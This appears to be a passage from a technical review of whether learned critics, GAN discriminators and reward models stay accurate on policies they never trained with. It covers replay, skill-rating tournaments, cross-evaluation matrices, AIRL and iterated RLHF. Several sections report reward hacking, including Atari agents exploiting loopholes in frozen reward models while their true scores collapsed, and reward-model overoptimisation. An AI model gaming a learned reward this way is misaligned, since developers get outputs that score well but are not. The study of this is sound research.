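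### What replay achieved

Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ρ = 0.5. They compared replay with the same method using only current negatives, in three pairs of runs for each student. Three language models judged the students' answers on four sets of prompts, three of which came from sources not used in training. A score of 50 means parity with the reference answer.

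Averaged over the four prompt sets, replay scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than current-only training, depending on the student and the judge. Replay scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these share prompts and answers and so aren't independent evidence. The gains are modest but not negligible compared with those from distillation itself. For example, one judge gave the original Qwen model 48.1, the current-only version 48.7 and the replay version 49.9.

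The discriminator's accuracy also became steadier. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's response above a new response from its own student:

| Accuracy over 748 updates | Current negatives only | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Measurements below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

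These figures come from one run of each method. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so the steadier accuracy could be due to a steadier student rather than a better discriminator.

Ma and colleagues had the final discriminator from each method score the same eight responses to each of 128 held-out prompts. The responses came from the warmed-up student from which both runs had started. The average rank correlation was 0.80, which means very roughly that the two discriminators ordered four in five pairs of responses the same way. Replay therefore changed what the discriminator learned, but this result doesn't show which one ranked responses better. Ma and colleagues did not test either discriminator on an independently trained policy.

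Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, found a larger effect with a longer memory. They trained one language model to answer questions and to tell the expert's answer from its own when shown both. Half of the critic's comparisons came from a buffer of all past answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the smallest model reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer and 35.4% without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers gave 35.7%. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie, and learning stopped.

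Even with the buffer, rewards oscillated when Cai and colleagues trained a model to write poetry. They also note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. Saving the critic a little later may therefore give a developer a rather different judge.

### Which policies replay covers

How far back the stored samples go determines which earlier checkpoints the critic can still judge. Ma and colleagues report that their pool of 4,096 comparisons covers only the last 16 steps of a 748-step run. That is enough to smooth out sudden changes, but the pool no longer contains examples of a fault that disappeared 100 steps ago. Cai and colleagues' buffer goes back to the start of training, though each early answer becomes a smaller share of it as training continues. Thanh-Tung and Tran doubt that storing samples can prevent forgetting when outputs are complex, because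 the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension.

With replay, the discriminator's error rate on the whole mixture limits its error rate on the pooled outputs. If ρ is 0.5 and the discriminator misjudges 2% of the mixture, it misjudges at most 4% of the pooled outputs, because they make up half of the mixture. The rate for a single past checkpoint can be higher, since all the errors might be on its outputs.

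No such limit applies to a policy outside the mixture. The critic's training may still cover a later checkpoint in practice if that checkpoint resembles recent ones or repeats an old fault. An independently trained policy, or one optimized against the frozen critic, can make mistakes that no past partner made. The repeated defence of KataGo likewise worked against the earlier adversaries but not against a newly trained one.

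## Testing discriminators on generators they never trained against

There are several theoretical reasons to expect a saved discriminator to misjudge unfamiliar generators, but finding out how often it does takes experiments. The simplest experiment is to swap the discriminators of two GANs. Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016) did this in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*. Each discriminator judged the other GAN's images, and the generator that fooled its opponent's discriminator more often won. The match was a tie unless the two discriminators made about equally many errors on real test images, since otherwise one of them might have overfitted its training data.

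Im and colleagues applied this rule loosely. They declared a winner in one CIFAR-10 match even though one discriminator made 28% more errors on real images than the other and the generators' success differed by only 0.1%. *CapsuleGAN* (2018) used the same contest but reported a tie on CIFAR-10, because one discriminator's accuracy on real images was only 0.72 times the other's.

Two results are too few to tell whether a discriminator is strong or the generator it faced is weak. If GAN 1 wins, it may have the better generator, the better discriminator or both, and the check on real images only partly distinguishes these cases.

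Im and colleagues also had their discriminators judge handwritten digits from DRAW, an image generator that trains without a discriminator. The digits looked very good to the researchers, but one discriminator classified 34.7% of them as real and another only 10.6%. The discriminators could therefore recognize images from a quite different kind of generator, but an image can be good even if it is easy to recognize as generated.

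### From matches to ratings

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) extended the contest to tournaments with dozens of players. In each match, a discriminator judges a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. The generator gets a point for every image the discriminator misjudges, real or generated. Suppose each batch has 64 images, and the discriminator accepts 16 generated images and rejects 4 real ones. The generator's win rate is then 20/128, or about 16%. A rate of 50% means the discriminator did no better than chance. Without the real images, a discriminator could get the highest rating by calling everything fake.

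The simplest summary of a generator's performance is its average win rate over all discriminators, but this average counts a win against a poor discriminator as much as a win against a good one. Olsson and colleagues therefore also used Glicko2, a rating system developed for games such as chess. It predicts each result from the players' current ratings, then raises the rating of a player who does better than predicted. Under the older Elo system, which works on the same principle, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. Glicko2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

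Giving each player a single rating assumes that a discriminator strong against one generator will tend to be strong against others. If a discriminator is good only against the generator it trained with, its rating won't show this because it averages results across generators. The ratings are therefore better for comparing generators than for finding out whether a particular discriminator transfers.

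### Twenty checkpoints of one GAN

The first tournament pitted every discriminator against every generator from 20 checkpoints of a DCGAN trained on photographs of house numbers. The generators' ratings improved over training much as two standard measures of image quality did. One was a classifier score, which is high when a trained digit classifier labels the images confidently and finds many different digits. The other was the Fréchet distance, which compares generated and real images by statistics of a classifier's internal features.

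Olsson and colleagues then left out all matches between checkpoints far apart in training, including some of the most informative ones, such as those between early generators and late discriminators. Without these, the average win rate no longer tracked progress, but the skill ratings still did.

A repeat of the test used 70,000 hand-drawn apples, for which no specialized classifier was available. The classifier trained on house numbers gave its best score to the untrained generator. The Fréchet distance stopped improving after 1,300 iterations, but the drawings kept looking better and the skill rating kept rising. Discriminators may therefore be most useful where no good measure of quality exists.

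These results come from a panel of 20 discriminators judging earlier and later checkpoints of their partner generator. Individual errors can cancel out across the panel, so a developer who saved only the last discriminator can't count on the same accuracy.

### Generators with other designs

The second tournament included six models that generate images of house numbers. Three were GANs with different training losses, and each supplied 20 discriminators and 20 generators. Two more were GANs that generate a requested digit. Their discriminators needed a label with every image, so only their generators could take part. The sixth, PixelCNN++, is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each pixel from earlier ones. It also played as a generator, as did a player that submitted real photographs.

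The last three models are the real test of transfer, since none of the 60 discriminators had trained against them. One of the two GANs that generate a requested digit got the highest skill rating of any model, just below the real photographs. The classifier score ranked this GAN above the real photographs, which can't be right if the aim is to imitate them. The Fréchet distance ranked it below two of the other GANs. Olsson and colleagues thought the skill rating best matched their own impression of the images.

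The skill rating agreed with the Fréchet distance on PixelCNN++, but the classifier score ranked it lower, below two of the GANs. Olsson and colleagues considered both rankings defensible because PixelCNN++ tended to produce blurry digits, while those two GANs tended to produce wobbly ones.

This is encouraging evidence that discriminators can rank unfamiliar generators, including one that isn't a GAN. But the final check on the rankings was the researchers' own visual judgment, and six models allow only a rough comparison. The size of the gaps between ratings also depended on which discriminators were used. Real photographs scored only slightly above the best generator here, but far above it in an earlier version with differently built discriminators. Because the discriminators judge images one at a time, a generator with very little variety could still get a high rating.

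Costa, Lourenço and colleagues (2020), in *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs*, used skill ratings to choose which generators and discriminators survived each generation. On handwritten digits, the ratings of the best generators followed the Fréchet distance almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.99, negative because a lower distance is better). On house numbers the correlation was −0.73, and the ratings sometimes overestimated bad generators. Selection by skill rating reached a Fréchet distance of 135, compared with 149 for random search and 119 for an ordinary GAN. These discriminators had trained against the generators they rated, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the errors.

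### Where the discriminators failed

Olsson and colleagues also trained a GAN to imitate a 50-dimensional normal distribution, a task that a generator can master almost completely. The generator did so by iteration 8,000, and from then on the discriminators no longer gave useful judgements. Theory predicts this when the generator succeeds, so a developer who waits until the generator is at its best before saving the discriminator may save one of the least useful ones.

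They solved the problem with discriminators from a Chekhov GAN, a variant in which each network also trains against ten past versions of its opponent. These discriminators could still judge poor generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect, because they could still recognize earlier faults. They rated generators from the ordinary GAN, which was trained separately, and their ratings matched the generators' true errors better than the ordinary discriminators' ratings did. The true errors were known exactly, but the test used normal distributions, which are a very simple case.

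In another test, Olsson and colleagues distorted real photographs in six ways, at nine strengths each, and had the discriminators from the second tournament rate them:

- **Noise** led to extremely low ratings at every strength, though the strongest noise did slightly better than medium noise.
- **Blur** hardly lowered the rating, perhaps because many of the real photographs are blurry.
- **Black rectangles** lowered the rating most when there were only a few small ones. Images that were largely or even completely black received a much milder penalty.

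Olsson and colleagues suggest that the discriminators rejected noise because generators often produce it early in training. They had no clear explanation for the rectangles. But an all-black image resembles neither the real examples nor the outputs of the generator the discriminator trained with, so training doesn't specifically teach the discriminator to reject it. A discriminator used as a filter could therefore catch familiar faults but let through much worse ones.

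### When to expect transfer

Olsson and colleagues left open when a discriminator is likely to judge other generators well. Pathak and Dufour (2023) give part of the answer in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*: transfer is likely when independently trained generators make the same mistakes. They trained new classifiers on images from frozen generators, so their results show what a discriminator could learn, but not what it retains after training alongside a generator.

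For small GANs trained on handwritten digits, a classifier trained on only one generator's images also recognized images from others well. For StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator of faces, a classifier needed training images from several generators to reliably recognize images from new ones; Pathak and Dufour used 15. All the generators for each task had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. A co-trained discriminator sees only one generator's images, so it may learn that generator's peculiarities instead of the faults it shares with others.

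Similarity to the training partner also seems to matter for cooperating agents. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) tested all 900 pairings of 30 trained agents and found that agents scored higher when a new teammate resembled the one they had trained with.

### Building a cross-evaluation matrix

A developer can measure transfer by training several critic–policy pairs independently and having every critic score every policy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a similar design for game-playing agents, training pairs that differed only in their random seeds and then mixing the pairs. On one map of a laser-tag game, agents that had trained together averaged a combined reward of 30.4, while agents from different pairs averaged 20.0, or 34% less. On a larger map, the drop was 72%. *Training Generalizable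 Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses the same all-pairs design.

For critics, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train several pairs on the same task with no contact between them, then freeze everything.
2. Collect fresh outputs from every policy on the same inputs, along with fresh reference outputs.
3. Have every critic score all of them. If the critics flag outputs, set each critic's threshold so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of reference outputs.
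4. Judge the same outputs by a standard that doesn't involve the critics, such as a correctness check or human comparisons.

The numbers below are invented. Three policy-critic pairs have trained on a task where a program can check whether an output is faulty. Each entry is the percentage of a policy's outputs that a critic flags, and the diagonal shows the results for each critic on the policy it trained with.

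| Invented example: outputs flagged | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | **12%** | 30% | 70% |
| Critic 2 | 28% | **10%** | 66% |
| Critic 3 | 34% | 32% | **40%** |
| Actually faulty | 20% | 20% | 60% |

On average, the critics flag 21% of outputs from the policies they trained with but 43% of outputs from other policies, so they seem to work twice as well on the others.

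### Why unseen policies can look easier to judge

This conclusion would be wrong, because part of the difference arises from policy 3 producing three times as many faulty outputs, so almost any critic will flag more of its outputs. The developer can correct for this by matching the policies for quality, for example by using a later checkpoint of policy 3 that also produces 20% faulty outputs. If no such checkpoint exists, the developer can compare only policies 1 and 2. In that comparison, critic 1 flags 12% of its partner's outputs and 30% of the other policy's.

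The remaining difference arises because each policy has learned to avoid what its own critic penalizes. Policy 1 was not trained to avoid what critic 2 penalizes, so critic 2 may flag its outputs for harmless patterns. Critic 1 flags 30% of policy 2's outputs when only 20% are faulty, so at least a third of those flags are false alarms.

To test whether the critics can detect faults, the developer can pair a good output with a faulty one from the same policy, repeat this for many pairs, and count how often each critic scores the good output higher, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

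| Invented example: pairs ranked correctly | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | **64%** | 55% | 58% |
| Critic 2 | 57% | **66%** | 54% |
| Critic 3 | 60% | 58% | **71%** |

Both outputs in each pair now come from the same policy, so a policy's overall fault rate no longer affects the comparison. The critics average 67% on their partners and 57% on other policies, which reverses the earlier result. Their advantage over chance falls from 17 points on their partners to 7 on other policies.

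Even this measure can understate how well a critic judges its partner's outputs, since the partner's remaining faults may be the ones the critic overlooks. That makes the difference between 67% and 57% less informative than the 57% itself, which directly measures how well the critics rank unseen policies' outputs.

The first table also shows why a critic shouldn't be used to compare the policy it trained with to another policy. Policies 1 and 2 are equally good, but critic 1 makes policy 1 look much better, and critic 2 does the same for policy 2. Critic 3, which trained with neither, flags them almost equally. Olsson and colleagues did not correct a related imbalance in their second tournament, where three of the GANs' generators played against some of their own discriminators and the other models did not.

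*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) reports a matrix of how accurately discriminators separated human text from text by two language models, one convolutional and one a transformer. The two models predicted text about equally well. The discriminators trained on outputs of frozen models, so neither model had adapted to them.

| Discriminator trained on text from | Accuracy on the convolutional model | Accuracy on the transformer |
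|---|---|---|
| The convolutional model | **92.9%** | 81.2% |
| The transformer | 86.5% | **87.9%** |

The two discriminators transfer about equally well when compared on the same text, down the columns. On convolutional text, the transformer-trained discriminator is 6.4 points worse than the convolutional-trained one, and on transformer text the convolutional-trained discriminator is 6.7 points worse. The paper calls the transformer-trained discriminator more robust because, across the rows, it loses only 1.4 points on the unfamiliar model, while the other loses 11.7. But the convolutional model's text is easier to detect, which raises the score of any discriminator tested on it.

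*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-2, describes tests of detectors on text from versions of the model they weren't trained on. Detectors trained on text from larger versions did well on text from smaller ones, but those trained on smaller versions did not do well on larger ones. This may be partly because the smaller models' text is easier to detect.

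Matching generators for quality can't remove the effect of adaptation. Pathak and Dufour trained a second group of face generators to fool a frozen classifier as well as their own discriminators. Similar classifiers, trained on other generators from the first group, detected 99.3% of the first group's images but only 2.8% of the second group's. New classifiers trained on the second group detected 99.6% of its images and almost none of the first group's. The two groups had average Fréchet distances of 37.0 and 36.6, so they were about equally good by that measure.

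*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) found that discriminators rely on statistical traces in a text, while people more easily notice errors of meaning. A critic can therefore easily identify a policy's outputs as machine-generated even when they are good by the standard that matters to users, so the ground truth has to come from outside the critics.

A matrix also contains less evidence than its number of entries suggests. Three pairs give nine entries, but entries in the same row share a critic and entries in the same column share a policy. Scoring more outputs makes each entry more precise but does not show how much the results would vary with new pairs, so a developer with a limited budget may learn more from training new pairs than from scoring more outputs.

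## Training a new agent on a learned reward

Relearning directly tests whether a critic can train a new policy, which a cross-evaluation matrix doesn't show. The experimenter trains a freshly initialized policy on the frozen reward, then measures the policy's performance by the true reward, which it never receives during training.

The new policy can train in the same environment as the original policy or in a changed one, such as a maze with its walls moved. In the same environment, the reward has to help an untrained policy improve even when it makes mistakes that the original policy stopped making long ago. In a changed environment, the reward also has to reflect progress toward the goal, not just along the route that used to lead there.

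### A better partner and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues ran their main relearning test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort. In each run, a reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step stretches of the partner's behaviour. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. The partner's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps, but the number of comparisons stayed fixed. McKinney and colleagues did ten runs at each training length and trained five new policies on each learned reward, with the same algorithm that had trained the partner.

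More training raised the true return of the policy trained alongside the reward, but lowered the true return of new policies trained on that reward. A developer who chose the reward whose original policy performed best would therefore tend to choose one of the worst for training new policies.

To find out why, McKinney and colleagues looked at the comparisons from one run at each extreme. Most of the behaviour in the 8-million-step run had a high true reward, while the behaviour in the 1-million-step run ranged from poor to good. They suggest that the reward model in the longer run overfitted to good behaviour and so guided a new agent poorly. This fits the results, but they didn't test it by changing only the data, for example by adding poor behaviour to the comparisons from a long run.

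Castellini, Devlin and colleagues measured this kind of bias in two grid games for teams of agents (*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, 2020). They trained a reward network alongside the agents, then tested it on situations drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The network's errors grew with team size in a game where agents spread out over landmarks, but stayed low in a pursuit game. A reward learned from a partner's behaviour can therefore be accurate outside the situations that behaviour produces.

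### Grid worlds and reward ensembles

McKinney and colleagues no longer saw the effect of longer partner training when they used a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. The partner and the new policies both improved with more training and then levelled off, with the new policies slightly ahead. Yet the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a standard measure of distance between reward functions.

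McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the partner either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. Another possible reason is that they computed the new policies exactly instead of training them by trial and error, so a reward that guides untrained policies poorly would do no harm.

Some new policies failed in a second grid, which had two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room, so the partners spent little time outside and the reward model had few examples from there. It gave some outside cells very high scores for no good reason, and a new policy could settle on one of those cells. Some new policies did much better than their partners, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

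McKinney and colleagues removed these failures by training an ensemble of five reward networks on different resamples of the comparisons and averaging their scores. Every new policy then did at least as well as its partner. The partners' own performance hardly changed, so evaluating only the partners would not have revealed the benefit.

A rough calculation shows why averaging can help so much. Suppose the errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the best visited cell scores 2 points above the true value of the unvisited ones. With one network, there is about a 99% chance that at least one unvisited cell scores higher than the best visited cell. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 0.1%. But if all five networks make the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

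### Frozen rewards in Atari games and later tests

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and a reward model fitted to comparisons. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. During co-training, the labeller sees such behaviour once it becomes common and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward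 models.

Forgetting is probably not the main cause, because these reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The new agents more likely found loopholes that no earlier version of the policy trained alongside the reward model had exploited.

Some learned rewards do work for training a new policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with a flawed reward written by a person and learned a correction from comparisons. New policies trained on the corrected reward were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. The handwritten part may have helped by giving sensible scores where there were no comparisons. When training ran much longer than during reward learning, the pandemic policy improved but the glucose policy got worse. Hatgis-Kessell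 and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as were used during reward learning.

An average over several runs can hide a failure. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), one policy trained on a frozen reward model reached a predicted return far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed. Because this happened in only one run, the average true performance hardly changed.

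### When the reward comes from a discriminator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. A popular related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's and trains the policy on the discriminator's scores. As in a GAN, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input once the policy matches the expert perfectly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the discriminator is therefore unsuitable as a reward.

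In practice, discriminators don't become perfectly constant, but they can still be poor rewards. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) trained new policies on rewards from a GAIL-style method, in the same environments where those rewards were learned. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the new policies ended with negative true returns. On three other simulated robots, they stopped improving well short of good performance.

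Sapora and colleagues trace the problem to a shortcut. Older methods trained the policy to completion after each change to the reward, so the final reward had already guided a full training run. GAIL makes only a few policy updates before changing the reward again. To get some of the old benefit at a lower cost, they made three main changes:

- The discriminator trains on the behaviour of all past policies.
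- The reward is the average of five discriminators, each with data from a different policy.
- The policy occasionally restarts from random weights, so the discriminator keeps seeing beginners.

With these changes, new policies did much better, though on some robots they needed a lot of training. The restarts supply the kind of data that McKinney and colleagues thought was missing from their long runs.

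### Taking the policy out of the discriminator

Fu and colleagues instead changed what the discriminator has to learn. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), it has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where s is the state (the current situation), a is an action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. The policy's designer can compute π(a|s), so the formula includes it directly and only f has to be learned. Rearranging gives

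log(D/(1 − D)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The policy trains on this quantity. The term −log π(a|s) rewards it for acting less predictably, and f serves as the reward.

To see what f learns, let ρ_E(s) and ρ(s) be how often the expert and the policy visit state s, and let π_E(a|s) be the expert's action probabilities. For an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) is the ratio of ρ_E(s)π_E(a|s) to ρ(s)π(a|s). Setting this equal to exp(f(s, a))/π(a|s) cancels the policy's action probabilities and leaves

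f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)).

The last term still depends on the partner, but it becomes zero once the partner visits each state as often as the expert does. At that point D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f equals log π_E(a|s), which is still higher for good actions than for bad ones. The earlier example with outputs A, B and C has only one state, so f is −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30 for either partner.

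### Why the reward still depends on the environment

AIRL assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward, including the bonus, that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s. The expert then chooses actions with probability

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s)), where V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all actions a′.

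Taking logarithms gives the advantage function, f(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the expert's overall prospects in that state.

The advantage depends on where actions lead. Suppose an expert reaches a goal by going left around a wall. The advantage function rewards going left, even after someone moves the wall and blocks that route.

Demonstrations from one environment aren't enough to tell which part of f describes the goal and which part describes the route to it. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, a form of reward shaping, never changes the best policy. Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future rewards and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long episode, the added terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, which no action can affect. But a learned reward that takes only the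 state s and action a as inputs can include these terms only by assuming which state s′ will follow. If the environment changes so that a different state follows, the terms no longer cancel.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

If the true reward r depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so g can learn the true reward while h learns the shaping. After training, the developer discards h and keeps g.

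For this to work, there must be only one way to split f, up to constants. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require chains of these links to connect all states. Any alternative h would have to differ from the original by the same amount at every state that can follow s. Because the links connect all states, that difference must be the same everywhere, so g can only be off by a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

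Fu and colleagues tested the method by training new policies on an ant with two disabled, shortened legs. The results are averages over five runs:

| What the developer carries over from the normal ant | True return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, without further training | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that scores whole episodes | −43.4 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
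| The true reward, for comparison | 315.5 |

GAIL's policy was nearly optimal on the normal ant but couldn't move the disabled one forward. The policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, though it reached only about 41% of the return possible with the true reward. In a maze with a moved wall, only the AIRL reward that depended on state alone consistently trained new policies to reach the goal.

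A state-only reward can't express a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL only to imitate an expert on HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8.

### Later criticism of AIRL

Other researchers often found that AIRL imitated experts poorly and that its rewards transferred badly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute much of this to the choice of training algorithm. They compared PPO, a standard algorithm, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. AIRL imitated experts better with SAC, but the resulting rewards transferred poorly. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well in five tests with altered mazes or ants, provided that the new policy was trained with SAC. The new policy then performed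 nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

As in HalfCheetah, the better policy was trained alongside the worse reward. These results also show that a new policy can fail because its training algorithm is too weak, so a relearning test should include, for comparison, a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a policy-dependent term that SAC's bonus leaves in the learned reward. Their proof may not account for the whole difference, because it assumes an expert who maximizes reward alone, while AIRL's derivation assumes one who maximizes reward plus the bonus.

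All six versions of the PPO reward saved late in training worked well for new policies. This is reassuring for a developer who has to choose a checkpoint, but the six came from a fairly short stretch of training, such as steps 4 million to 5 million in the mazes.

Zhang and colleagues also challenge the condition that all states be linked. They argue that AIRL can't recover the reward in an environment with three linked states, where the agent can never leave two of them and the third leads to each of the three with equal probability. This is clear if every action has the same effect, because the expert's goal then can't be inferred from its choices. They propose a stricter condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, but it doesn't solve this problem, because an environment that moves at random among all its states, whatever the agent does, can also satisfy it.

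### New starting points and goals

A developer may also want to keep the environment's dynamics but change the agent's starting point or target. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that AIRL and similar methods give high rewards near the demonstrations and uniformly low rewards elsewhere, so a policy that starts far from any demonstration gets little guidance.

The BC-IRL method updates a policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to make that difference smaller after the next update. Since the policy explores as it learns, the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrations.

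They first compared methods on a simple task in which a point has to move to the centre of a plane. The table shows the average final distance from the goal, over three runs:

| Method | Partner policy | New policy, same starting area | New policy, new starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

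Guided cost learning, an older method, trained a policy that performed perfectly, but the reward learned alongside it couldn't train a new policy, even from the same starting area. The rewards from f-IRL and AIRL could train new policies from that area but not from new starting points. AIRL's reward was better than the table suggests. With three times as much training, new policies came within 0.08 of the goal, so the reward peaked near the right place, but that peak was hard to find.

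Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The demonstrations covered targets in a small cube, and the hardest test drew targets from a cube with about 21 times the volume. New policies succeeded 76% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's. Reusing AIRL's old policy gave 38%, so training a new policy on AIRL's reward brought no benefit in this test. On targets from the original cube, the success rates had been similar, at 100% with BC-IRL's reward and 96% with AIRL's.

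### Learning from more than one environment

Without an assumption such as AIRL's state-only reward, demonstrations from one environment are often not enough to learn a reward that still works when the dynamics change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of expert behaviour, a reward can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still have the wrong best policy under new dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a single expert is enough for small changes.

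Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If an expert goes left when the wall blocks the right and goes right when it blocks the left, a reward for reaching the goal can explain both choices, while a reward for going left explains only the first. The same paper proves that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward can be enough for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics, if the experts' environments differ enough.

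*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing those environments. The algorithm first collects demonstrations in every available environment, then collects more wherever they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they don't cover a reward network that learns its own features.

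## Language-model reward models on later checkpoints and other models

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons between answers written by one policy or a few. Their target doesn't depend on the policy, but they can still misjudge a later checkpoint or a different model whose answers are unlike any in their training data. Less obviously, a reward model can rank a new policy's answers correctly and still be a poor reward for training that policy.

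### How a policy outgrows its reward model

As a policy trains, the labelled answers become less representative of what it writes. Suppose that before training, 1% of its answers start with a long, useless preamble, and that the reward model scores these answers 1 point too high. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, only about 20 of the 2,000 answers have the preamble, which may be too few for the reward model to learn that it is worthless. If scores are otherwise equal and the KL penalty has strength 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of answers with the preamble to answers without it by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, so that 60% of its answers have the preamble.

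If developers now label 1,000 comparisons between the new policy's answers, about 1,200 of the 2,000 answers will have the preamble, and the labels will soon expose the error. This is why, in iterated training, developers label the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The reward model stays frozen within each round, whereas co-training keeps updating it.

### Four rounds of labelling and training

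Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, so they could compute the "true" score of any answer. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

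1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7B model picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on the comparisons.
3. A policy trained against the frozen reward model for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed with long training, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats (natural-log units). Answers had at most 256 tokens, so by then the policy was choosing tokens that were, on average, at least twice as likely as under the starting policy. In the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence if the policy restarted from its original weights in each round.

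Wolf and colleagues tested reward models trained on only the latest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone.

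Pooling probably did best mainly because it supplied more data. By the fourth round, the pool contained 4,000 comparisons, while each alternative had 1,000. If variety were the main advantage, the mixed sample should have come close to the pool's results, because it covered the same policies. Wolf and colleagues didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy alone, so we can't tell from their results whether old comparisons are as useful as new ones. But the old ones are already labelled, so reusing them requires only more training time.

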